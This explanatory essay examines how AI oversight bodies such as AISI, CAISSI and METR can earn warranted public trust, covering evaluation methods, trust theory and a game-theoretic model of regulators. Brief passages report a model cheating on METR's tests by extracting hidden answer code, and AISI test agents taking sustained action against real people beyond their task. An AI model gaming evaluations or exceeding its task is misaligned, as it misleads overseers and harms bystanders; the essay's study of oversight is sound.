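# Earning Warranted Public Trust in AI Oversight Bodies

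## What are AI oversight bodies, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI oversight body is a government agency or private organisation that tests, monitors or regulates AI systems on behalf of the public. These bodies concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models, like those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build, and look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. They also study AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for signs that people could lose control of them. The UK launched what it calls the world's first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety only in November 2023.

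Very few people can check what these bodies do. Someone who reads that a testing institute found no alarming abilities in a new model cannot rerun the tests, and usually cannot even see them, so they have to decide whether to believe the institute.

### Regulators, testing institutes and private evaluators

Regulators have legal powers. The EU AI Office, for example, is part of the European Commission and implements the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Kore and Dhawan point out in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the office also houses a safety unit, which ties technical evaluation directly to enforcement.

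Elsewhere governments have tended to keep the two apart by setting up testing institutes, which examine models and advise ministers but generally, as Kore and Dhawan note, cannot regulate anyone. The oldest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Before February 2025 it was called the AI Safety Institute, and under that name it described itself as "not a regulator" and as a "supplementary layer of oversight", with no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It also cannot require companies to give it access to their models. After a run of testing accidents in the summer of 2026, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* noted that Britain had still not announced mandatory testing. In September,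 Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test.

The American counterpart sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Earlier in 2026 it was still CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now CAISSI, and the official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

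Private evaluators have no public authority. METR, a non-profit research organisation, tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks of losing control of AI. The kinds of body therefore overlap in practice, since a private evaluator is helping a regulator decide how to measure those risks.

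### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the model is released. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before it was renamed, is the fullest public account of how a state institute runs these tests.

Before they receive a model, researchers design the tests, decide how to score them, and draft the report, including the form its headline claims will take. They do this early partly because they have little time between getting the model and its release, and partly so that the results cannot influence their choice of method. They also need baseline scores from people or earlier models, because it is hard to judge how dangerous a model is from its raw score alone.

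Once the institute has access, it begins with automated tests. These are sets of questions that software can mark, and tasks for agents, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. This stage takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results look worrying, staff move to slower methods. In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful help out of the model or break its safeguards. The most demanding method, the human uplift study, compares how well people do a task with the AI and with existing tools such as internet search. Testing at this depth can take several weeks. The AI Security Institute presented this tiered scheme as a pilot and an ideal it was still working towards.

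Private evaluations follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale, and they rely more on what the company is willing to disclose. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and could see the model's reasoning. METR's main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member.

A citizen can do almost none of this. Before release they do not have the model, and after release they have only the public version, which comes with safeguards. The AI Security Institute holds that good testing requires a version trained only to be helpful, with the safeguards switched off, as well as regular technical discussions with the company's own specialists. The AI Safety Institute kept the details of its tests confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results, and it aimed to publish only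 a selection of its findings. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* bases its case for a state body partly on the claim that only governments have the sensitive knowledge needed to evaluate threats to national security.

Car safety is a useful contrast. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts how a US federal agency runs cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. A layperson could not afford to repeat a crash test either, but can see roughly what happened and what counts as a bad result.

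With AI models, even the test result may depend on a judgement call. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. But the model often cheated. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Readers therefore need to know how METR handled the cheating to interpret the number.

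### Trust as a relation between a person, a body and a task

Trusting a body means being willing to rely on it for something that matters without personally checking its work. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin describes trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. In everyday speech, people leave out X because the context makes it clear. With oversight bodies, the context often doesn't, so leaving out X is misleading.

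METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 shows how narrow the X can be. METR (2026) set out to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or assess alignment, that is, whether the model's behaviour and aims are the ones its developers intended. A person could therefore trust METR's answer completely without learning whether the model is safe to use. Similarly, whether to trust AISI to measure a model's skill at hacking depends on its staff and methods, but it would be a mistake to trust it to keep a dangerous model off the market, because it cannot do that.

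Reliance is different from trust, although the definition of trust mentions it. Reliance is something a person does, sometimes unwillingly or unknowingly. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot whose developer fixed a weakness that AISI had found. The hospital relies on AISI's work even if nobody there has heard of AISI. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, makes a further distinction using the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. People who trust a safety institute expect more than regularity from it, because they believe it has accepted a responsibility towards them. If it hid a finding, they would have a grievance as well as a bad outcome.

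Confidence is the expectation, based on past performance, that things will go as they should. Scholars disagree about where confidence ends and trust begins. *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (Duenas-Cid and Calzati, 2023) contrasts the views of two sociologists. For Niklas Luhmann, people have confidence when they do not consider the risks at all. For Anthony Giddens, confidence is certainty based on knowledge, and trust bridges the gap between that certainty and faith. On either view, confidence depends on past experience. Most people turn on a tap without thinking about the water inspectorate. AI oversight bodies that began work in 2023 or later have had little chance to earn that kind of confidence, especially as the technology changes every few months, so anyone who willingly relies on them does so mostly out of trust.

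Trust in an oversight body is also separate from trust in an AI product. Duenas-Cid and Calzati explain that a technology has no good or ill will, so trusting it means expecting it to deliver the results it should, and moral questions apply to the people who make or use it. Trusting an oversight body can even be a reason to trust a product less. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested with the same set-up, so a reader who trusts METR should be less confident that the model will follow a task's rules.

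Acceptance of AI, meaning willingness to see it built and used, is also distinct from trust in an oversight body. Someone may accept AI because it saves them an hour a day, with no view on who tests it, while someone else may think well of the testers and still want the technology stopped. Research on digital technology often conflates acceptance and trust. Duenas-Cid and Calzati observe that studies sometimes treat trust as a condition for adopting a technology and sometimes as a result of adopting it, which causes confusion unless researchers say which they mean.

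### Distrust and the absence of trust

A person who has never heard of CAISSI neither trusts nor distrusts it. Distrust means expecting someone to do harm and being watchful as a result. Duenas-Cid and Calzati criticize most research for treating distrust as the low end of a scale of trust, and they side with scholars who argue that it has separate causes and effects. They report that trust can persist merely because nothing has counted against it, whereas a few targeted pieces of information can produce distrust.

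The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that trust in a society needs some "institutionalized distrust", meaning standing arrangements for checking on those who hold power. An AI oversight body is one such arrangement. It exists because governments and the public do not want to take AI companies at their word, but they then have to decide whether to trust the body itself.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

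*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, gives the most widely used account of what leads one party to trust another. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do a particular thing that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. Three perceived qualities of the other party increase that willingness. Ability is skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most when they know little about the other party. The outcome of trusting a party affects how they see it the next time.

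Mayer and his colleagues had working relationships in mind, such as those between employees and managers. Their model fits less naturally when applied to a public body that most citizens will never deal with, but it is still a good way to sort questions about trust.

For a testing institute, ability means being able to find out what a model can do, and to do so safely. The number of technical staff is weak evidence of this. The AI Security Institute gave stronger evidence when it admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out model capabilities close to the most a determined user could reach. In August 2026, it also reported a safety incident in which AI agents with internet access, during a test of hacking skills, took sustained action against real people that went beyond anything their task called for.

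Benevolence is harder to judge, because an institute may have to serve several interests. NIST's list of tasks for CAISI includes evaluating biological and chemical weapons risks, serving as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This doesn't show ill will towards the public, but it leaves a citizen who cares most about safety unsure which task would take priority if they conflicted.

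A body shows integrity when it is honest even though honesty may harm it. AISI made its own accident public, paused its riskiest cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a rethink of how it designs them. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes by the end of September. The incident counts against AISI's ability and in favour of its integrity, although the evidence that it made the changes again comes from AISI itself.

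A reader may also be sure that an evaluator is skilled and honest, yet doubt that it was free to report everything it thought important. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a clear case. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. In the terms of Hardin's formula, a reader may trust METR to measure the model but hesitate to trust it to report fully. METR did disclose the arrangement at the top of its post, and the unflattering finding about cheating survived the review, but an outsider cannot know what else might have appeared without it. Such terms vary between evaluations. For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

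These judgements about skill, motives or freedom to speak can be wrong. Trust belongs to the person who relies on a body, while trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and commitment to the public's interest that the body actually has for a given task. For example, an institute could lose its best testers in a month without any citizen trusting it less.

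## Why aim for warranted trust and not simply for more trust?

Several philosophers and political scientists have argued that the goal should be for people to trust the bodies that deserve it and withhold trust from the ones that don't. Governments and companies often treat public trust in AI simply as something to increase.

### The case for raising trust

Political scientist Pippa Norris's *In praise of skepticism* (2022) lists the benefits people usually claim for a culture of trust: markets and organisations run more smoothly, governments gain legitimacy, and large groups act together more easily.

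The EU applied similar reasoning to AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), the drafters of the AI Act assumed that people would not want to pay for a public service that used AI they distrusted. They reasoned that if the law dealt with the risks, people would trust the technology more, buy and use more of it, and so encourage innovation.

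Trust may also make rules easier to apply. *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance* (2025) argues that governments cannot govern a new technology effectively without trust. Suppose a testing institute warned hospitals about a dangerous weakness in a chatbot. Hospitals that trusted the institute could act the same day. The others would want to check the finding first, and most of them have no means of doing so.

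A new body may need some trust before it has done much to earn it. British law does not oblige developers to hand over their models, and good engineers can easily find other work. If everyone distrusted an institute, it would soon have fewer models to test and fewer people to test them. This is probably the best argument for raising trust whether or not it is warranted, since it applies even to a mediocre body that could improve.

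But all these benefits depend on the body getting things right. If the warning about the chatbot were mistaken, the trusting hospitals would switch off a useful tool sooner than the suspicious ones.

### Well-placed trust and well-placed distrust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), argues that trust benefits the people who give it only if they place it well, and that badly placed trust mainly benefits swindlers. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, she gave the example of investors who trusted too much and gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life", she said, and proposed that people should aim to place and refuse trust intelligently.

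O'Neill also thinks that an institution cannot pursue trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. The institution can only behave well and help people see whether it does.

Officials may still target trust because it is easy to measure. A pollster can find out in a week how many people trust doctors or journalists. Finding out who deserves trust is much harder, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed, and a poll can't reveal it. O'Neill compares inferring trustworthiness from a poll to an advertisement's argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and she replies that they certainly can.

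*Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, by Stoker, Jennings and Norris, develops this point by distinguishing four cases, based on whether people trust an institution and whether it deserves their trust. The cases are shown here for hospitals deciding whether to act on a testing institute's reports.

| | The institute is trustworthy | The institute is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals trust it | Sceptical trust: they act on sound warnings | Credulous trust: they act on careless reports |
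| Hospitals do not trust it | Cynical mistrust: they ignore sound warnings | Sceptical mistrust: they ignore careless reports and look for better advice |

The word "sceptical" is a little confusing here, because it covers everyone who judged correctly, whether they trust or not. Stoker and his colleagues originally called the top-right combination "compliant" trust, while Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* calls it "credulous".

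A successful campaign for more trust moves people from the bottom row of the table to the top. This corrects a mistake in the left-hand column but creates one in the right-hand column. Campaigners who don't know which column applies can't tell whether they are doing good or harm.

Stoker and colleagues tried the scheme on 58 societies, comparing survey answers about confidence in national political institutions with the World Bank's estimates of how well each country is governed. Norway and Sweden scored high on both, and Iraq, Mexico and Peru scored low on both. In China, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Belarus and Russia, people expressed more confidence than the quality of government seemed to justify. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how much confidence is warranted at a given governance score, so the boundaries between quadrants are partly the researchers' choice. The United States,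 Australia and France fell close to a boundary.

Norris concludes from surveys in more than 100 societies that the risks of credulous trust get too little attention. Cynicism can seem the bigger problem because it is what people usually mean by a crisis of trust. Another reason may be that a regulator hears from people who suspect it, while people who wrongly believe it has things under control have no reason to complain.

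### Trusting a good body for a bad reason

The table leaves out people's reasons, which also matter. A woman might trust a testing institute because its reports carry the government's crest. If the institute is excellent, she belongs in the top-left cell with everyone else who judged correctly. But she is right only by luck, because the crest would be on the reports whether or not the testing was any good. If the institute lost its best staff, she would go on trusting it.

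Her neighbour trusts the same institute because outside researchers regularly check its reports, and he thinks they would have objected publicly if the work were poor. He could be wrong, since researchers miss things. But his reason, unlike hers, is connected to the quality of the work. If the testing got worse, he would have a fair chance of hearing about it and changing his mind.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and three colleagues gave an influential account of this difference. They called trust in an AI system warranted only when it results from the system's actual trustworthiness. One could test this by making the system worse and seeing whether users trust it less. If they don't, something else was producing their trust. The same idea applies to institutions, but usually only as a thought experiment, because nobody can sabotage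 a regulator to see what happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several senses in which trust can be warranted, including justified trust, which minimizes the danger of trusting, and well-grounded trust, which removes it. Roughly speaking, the woman's trust is well-grounded, since the institute won't let her down, but it isn't justified. Conversely, someone fooled by a very skilful fraud had good reasons to trust but was still wrong. For trust to be warranted, the body must deserve it, and the person must have evidence that would probably have been different if the body didn't deserve it.

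People may quite often trust for bad reasons. *Earned, Not Manufactured* argues that people's trust in chatbots often comes from cognitive biases, human-like cues and the design of the conversation, and that these can produce trust whether or not the chatbot meets any standard. An official crest or a confident press release might well produce trust in an oversight body in the same way.

A government should care why people trust an oversight body, even when the body deserves their trust. One reason is that institutions change, and people who trust for a bad reason won't notice when they do. Another is that a body the public would trust however well or badly it worked loses no public esteem by working badly.

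### Acceptable risk and calibrated trust

Laws and policies do not always keep these ideas apart. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) accuse the EU of confusing trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The AI Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are, bans a few, and sets requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Under this approach, AI counts as trustworthy if its remaining risks are acceptable.

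Calling a risk acceptable means deciding how much harm to tolerate for some benefit, and usually one group decides this on behalf of another. Suppose a benefits office uses software that wrongly flags one claimant in a thousand as a fraud. Lawmakers may find that acceptable, but a claimant who loses her income may disagree, even if she accepts their figure for the error rate. She also can't tell from the error rate whether the office would admit and correct a mistake, which she would need to know before she could sensibly trust it.

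After reviewing research on trust in the public sector's use of AI, Laux and his colleagues concluded that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its regulation can achieve. In an earlier version of the paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) doubted that the EU's AI Act would succeed in "engineering" citizens' trust, and warned that actual trust might not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use.

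*Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, so the Act's drafters could reply that the law is there to make AI safer and that any gain in trust is a welcome side effect. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) describes the Act as an attempt to create an "epistemic environment of trust". If that means giving people better grounds for deciding what to trust, it is close to what O'Neill wants. Equating acceptable risk with trustworthiness is still a practical problem, because an official who does so will see a certified product and conclude that anyone who distrusts it must be misinformed.

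In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti argue that much research on public attitudes to AI focuses on how to raise trust and pays little attention to whether the systems deserve it. They trace this to an interest in getting people to accept and use the technology. An authority that tries to maximise trust regardless of how well its AI performs may produce what they call "manufactured trust". They agree that unconditional distrust can do damage, but they want to keep some "healthy skepticism" because it pushes authorities to use AI fairly and openly.

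*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) summarises Busuioc and Maggetti's 2026 article, *Worthy of Trust?*, as a case against maximising trust without qualification and for calibrated trust grounded in vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. Busuioc and Maggetti write about AI systems, particularly those that governments use, but their argument applies to oversight bodies with little change.

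*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines calibrated trust as trust that is aligned with trustworthiness, and stresses that both change over time. The woman who trusts the crest has the right level of trust today, but only by coincidence. If her trust were calibrated, it would fall if the institute got worse and rise if it got better.

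Averages can also mislead. If half the public trusted a mediocre institute completely and the other half not at all, a survey would show moderate trust on average. That is about what the institute deserves, even though everyone surveyed would have misjudged it.

### Do citizens know enough to trust?

So far the argument has assumed that ordinary people can get evidence about an oversight body. Russell Hardin, who analysed trust as a relation between two parties and a task, doubted that most citizens know enough to trust a government. On his account, I trust you when I have reason to think that you will take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. A patient can know this about her doctor, but hardly about the officials in a ministry, most of whom she has never heard of. She may expect the ministry to perform as it has in the past, but for Hardin that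 does not count as trust. AI oversight bodies look like an especially bad case because their records are short and some of their work is secret.

The usual reply is that citizens can rely on other people who do check. O'Neill points out that we do this all the time. Someone who knows little about computers can still buy one sensibly by looking at the brand and the guarantee. Investors who could never examine a company's books look for a clean audit, and parents read the inspectors' report on a school. O'Neill calls this indirect evidence and thinks a complex society can't do without it. For a testing institute, the people checking might be academics, journalists, foreign institutes, or companies that feel unfairly treated. A citizen then only needs to judge whether these people would find bad work and say so, which is still difficult but much easier than understanding the tests.

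There is some evidence that the public as a whole can match its trust to the quality of government. Norris (2022), in *Trust in Government Redux*, compared trust in government with expert ratings of how well countries are governed. She divided the countries by how free people are to speak and to get information from independent sources. In the 43 open societies, higher trust went with better government on every measure she tried, including control of corruption, the rule of law and effectiveness. In the 35 closed societies, she found no such link with the World Bank's measures of those three, and people expressed more trust the more autocratic the regime was.

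Presumably very few of the people surveyed in open societies had studied their government's performance in detail. The pattern fits the idea that a free press and open criticism did much of the checking for them, but it doesn't prove it. These are correlations between countries, and Norris notes that people under repressive governments may hide what they think from an interviewer. Education also seems to matter. In open societies with less educated populations, the positive link disappeared, and for two of the measures it reversed. A government's work is also far more visible in daily life than a testing institute's. People notice whether the schools work and whether officials ask for bribes, but not whether a model evaluation was thorough.

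Over the 20 or 30 years before O'Neill's lecture, Britain and other countries built ever more elaborate systems for holding professionals and institutions to account, while polls generally recorded falling trust in those professionals and institutions. O'Neill suspects that many of these systems produce evidence that non-experts can't use. One of her examples is the medical consent form, which patients sign without understanding. The people who check an oversight body can help citizens only if citizens can understand their reports.

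A weaker form of Hardin's objection still holds. Citizens rarely know what motivates the staff of an oversight body, so if trust requires that knowledge, they rarely trust one. But they can often learn something about whether misconduct would come to light. That is enough to decide sensibly whether to rely on the body, which is the decision that matters most in practice.

### A game between users, developers and regulators

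If people can tell good regulators from bad ones, their trust may affect how regulators behave. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *Trust AI Regulation?* using evolutionary game theory. In this kind of model, players tend to copy others in the same position who are doing better, rather than work out their own best move.

The model has three populations, and each round brings together one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or doesn't use it. The developer either complies with safety rules or skips them. The regulator either enforces the rules or cuts corners to save money.

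In one set of simulations, a safe system is worth 4 points to the user, a sale is worth 4 to the developer, and the regulator receives 4 in funding whenever the user adopts. The developer loses 0.5 by complying, and the regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing. A developer that cheats under an enforcing regulator loses 1.5, and the regulator loses another 0.5 by punishing it. An unsafe system is worth 4ε to the user, where ε (epsilon) represents how risky unsafe AI is. If ε is positive, the user is better off with unsafe AI than with none, and if it is negative, the user is worse off.

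The table gives each player's points when the user adopts. The last column shows the regulator's points if users instead refuse to adopt whenever the regulator cuts corners.

| Developer | Regulator | User | Developer's points | Regulator's points | Regulator's points if trust is conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
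| Cheats | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheats | Cuts corners | 4ε | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A user who avoids an AI system gets nothing from it. The developer and the regulator earn nothing either, but the developer still pays for any compliance and the regulator for any enforcement.

Suppose first that users' trust is unconditional, meaning that they cannot take the regulator's conduct into account. The regulator then earns more by cutting corners, whatever the developer does (4 points against 3.5 or 3). Regulators copy the most successful among them, so enforcement disappears. Developers then face no penalties and stop complying. Bigger fines don't help, because no regulators are left to impose them. The outcome for users depends on ε. If unsafe AI is still better than none, everyone adopts it, and if it is harmful, nobody adopts any AI.

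The equations show this more generally. Let *x* be the share of users who trust, *y* the share of developers who comply and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. A developer's advantage from complying is

$$u x z - c_P,$$

where $u$ is the punishment and $c_P$ the cost of compliance. When $z$ is zero, the size of $u$ makes no difference. A regulator's advantage from enforcing is

$$-c_R - x(1-y)v,$$

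where $c_R$ is the cost of enforcement and $v$ the cost of punishing a cheat. This is always negative.

**Rewards for good regulators.** Next, Alalawi and colleagues let the government pay regulators a reward, $b_{fo}$, for catching developers that cheat. A regulator's advantage from enforcing becomes

$$-c_R + x(1-y)(b_{fo} - v).$$

Enforcement can be worthwhile for regulators only if the reward is larger than $c_R$ and $v$ together. Even a generous reward becomes a weaker incentive as cheating declines, because regulators collect it only when they catch a cheating developer. In one set of simulations, the reward exceeded the cost of punishment by 1.5 points. If every user adopts, the equations then imply that regulators are better off enforcing only while more than a third of developers are cheating, and that developers are better off complying only while more than a third of regulators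 are enforcing.

The result can be an endless cycle. Cheating spreads, so regulators start enforcing. Developers then comply, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch, so they relax enforcement and cheating returns. Users keep trusting throughout, even when cheating is common. This is the better case, where unsafe AI is still worth having. When unsafe AI was harmful, rewards produced no trust in the simulations with populations of 100.

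**Trust only in effective regulators.** In the third version, everyone can see whether a regulator enforces the rules, and conditional users adopt AI only if it does. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its funding from these users, which changes its calculation to

$$-c_R + b_R x + (b_{fo} - v)x(1-y),$$

where $b_R$ is the funding that comes with adoption. The new term, $b_R x$, doesn't depend on catching anyone. Regulators therefore have a reason to keep enforcing after all the developers have started to comply, and the cycle stops.

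According to these equations, a state in which users trust, developers comply and regulators enforce can last if the punishment for cheating exceeds the cost of compliance ($u > c_P$) and the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement ($b_R > c_R$). With an enforcement cost of 0.5 and funding of 4, Alalawi and colleagues found that conditional trust led to full trust and safe development. This held whether or not unsafe AI was harmful, and for any size of reward.

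They then raised the cost of enforcement to 5, more than the funding of 4, and conditional trust was no longer enough. If unsafe AI was harmful, trust and safety never developed. If unsafe AI was mildly useful, conditional trust reduced adoption, because users avoided products that would have helped them a little. So when effective regulation is too expensive to provide and the dangers are small, people who insist on it can end up worse off than people who trust anything.

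### What the result depends on

The game gives a clear reason to prefer discerning trust to trust in general, but that reason depends heavily on several of the game's assumptions.

The most important is that users know for certain which regulators are effective. Nobody in the third version can trust a bad regulator by mistake, so the model skips the hardest part of the problem. A small change to the payoffs, which Alalawi and colleagues do not make, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that all developers comply and all users try to trust only effective regulators, but make mistakes. They correctly refuse to trust a share *q* of the regulators that cut corners, and wrongly refuse to trust a share *r* of those that enforce. Enforcement then pays only if

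$$(q - r)\,b_R > c_R.$$

With funding of 4 and enforcement costs of 0.5, *q* has to exceed *r* by more than one eighth. So while enforcement costs are low, users don't need to be very good at judging regulators, but they do need to treat good and bad ones differently. Completely credulous users never refuse anyone, so *q* and *r* are both zero, and completely cynical users refuse everyone, so both are one. In either case the difference is zero, and the regulator has no reason to do its job. Trusting an institute because of its crest has the same problem, since a crest does nothing to separate *q* from *r*.

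The model also assumes that regulators receive funding only when people adopt AI. Conditional trust works in the model because users can take that money away. Real users have much less power over AISI, which is part of a government department and doesn't earn more when people adopt a chatbot. Public distrust could still affect its budget through ministers and elections, but slowly and unreliably. The model fits private auditors better, and Alalawi and colleagues mention them as an example of regulators that may act in their own interests.

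The model also has a population of regulators that copy each other's successes, whereas a country usually has one regulator for a given job. Enforcement in the model punishes developers without stopping the sale, so a user who adopts an unsafe product is harmed even when the regulator does its work.

In the game, people who stay away from AI always score zero, so nobody else's AI can hurt them. That assumption is reasonable for a bad medical app, but not for the dangers that AI oversight bodies mostly look for, such as help with biological weapons, where the victims may never have used the system. Refusing to adopt a product doesn't protect them, and they may not be customers who could withhold their money. For these risks, the pressure on regulators would have to come from voters, courts or legislatures, which the game leaves out.

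Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their model. Its users can't choose between AI systems, its companies can't move to countries with laxer rules, and it doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies. To make users more discerning in practice, they recommend a register of models, so that people can see which evaluation belongs to which system. They also suggest that evaluators publish their planned experiments in advance and later explain how they dealt with surprises.

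The journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2026), reports the same main results under the same conditions on risk and cost. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gives the three roles to AI language models and only sometimes lets the users see the regulator's reputation. This setup can show whether the language models behave as the equations predict, but it is weak evidence about what people would do.

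*Trust or Check?* (2026) addresses a more basic limitation of earlier models of this kind, which treat trust as a single decision to adopt. In its game, users deal with the same developer repeatedly, and trusting means checking less often. This is closer to how people come to rely on most things. The game also suggests that trust can weaken the evidence it rests on, since users who rarely check may be slow to notice when the product gets worse.

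## Does trust in regulators lower the risk people see in a technology?

People who trust the authorities in charge of a technology tend to see less risk in it, but the link is usually weak, and researchers disagree about whether trust is the cause. Nearly all the evidence comes from hazards other than AI, mainly nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food.

Officials have often assumed that trust lowers perceived risk. In 1990 the US Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, said that running a nuclear waste site in New Mexico well would raise his department's credibility. He expected this to make the public more willing to accept the department's work at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it wanted to bury highly radioactive waste. Most people in Nevada opposed that plan and thought the risk was high. Nuclear experts thought it was very low, and a lack of trust seemed an obvious explanation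 for the gap.

### From trust to acceptance

Flynn, Mertz and colleagues (1991) tested this explanation in *A Structural Model Analysis of Public Opposition to a High-Level Radioactive Waste Facility*, using a telephone survey of Nevada residents from autumn 1989. The survey had 500 respondents, a response rate of 74%, and the analysis used the 291 who had answered every relevant question.

The researchers measured trust with three questions about the Department of Energy: how much people trusted it to do the right thing about the repository, whether its studies were objective, and whether it would promptly admit to accidents. They measured perceived risk in two ways. They asked six questions about how likely various accidents were, and they asked people to give the first image that came to mind when they heard the words "underground nuclear waste repository" and rate how positive or negative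 it was. Nearly four in five rated their image very negative.

Flynn and colleagues then fitted a structural model, in which researchers draw arrows between a few underlying attitudes and a program estimates how strong each arrow must be to reproduce the pattern of answers. The arrow from trust to perceived risk was estimated at −0.82, a very strong relationship for survey data. On the usual standardised scale, this means that someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average would see risk 0.82 standard deviations below average.

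Trust had no significant direct effect on opposition to the repository, so any influence it had must have gone through perceived risk. Perceived risk increased opposition directly, and also indirectly, because people who saw more danger expected the repository to give Nevada a bad name and drive tourists away. The prospect of new jobs and public revenue made no significant difference, although people were well aware of it. The journal version, *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository* (1992), reports the same pattern.

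*The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) proposes that people who trust the institutions that use gene technology see less risk and more benefit in it, and that these two judgements determine whether they accept it. The model fitted answers from 1,001 Swiss citizens very well, and it worked for both women and men. But women were less willing than men to accept the technology, even though they expressed more trust. They saw about as much risk in it as men did, and less benefit. So even if the model is right, a group with more trust won't necessarily be more accepting, because other things also affect how much benefit people see.

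Both studies are about trust in organisations that run or use a technology, which is not quite the same as trust in a regulator. The Department of Energy was in charge of the repository programme, and Siegrist asked about institutions that used gene technology or modified products. In AI, the closest equivalent would be trust in a company such as OpenAI, not in the institute that tests its models.

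### How much does trust explain?

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought that researchers had exaggerated the importance of trust. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), he put the typical correlation between trust and perceived risk at about 0.3. At that level, only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in perceived risk goes with variation in trust.

A much larger recent study, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024), found an even weaker link. It surveyed 1,070 people, who were US residents recruited online and students in Germany and the Netherlands, about 33 hazards ranging from bicycles to nuclear weapons. This study did measure people's confidence in the authorities regulating each hazard.

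| Study | Whom people were asked about | Correlation or path | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | The department planning a nuclear waste repository | −0.82 | 67% |
| Sjöberg | Varies, as this is a typical figure for the field | About 0.3 in size | 9% |
| Pauer and colleagues | Authorities regulating 33 hazards | −0.22 | 5% |

The −0.22 compares people's average ratings across all the hazards. When Pauer and colleagues analysed the ratings hazard by hazard, one standard deviation more trust was associated with 0.16 standard deviations less perceived risk, or roughly 0.3 points on their seven-point scale. The hazard being rated mattered far more than trust in its regulators. People rated nuclear power, for example, about two points riskier than hydroelectric power.

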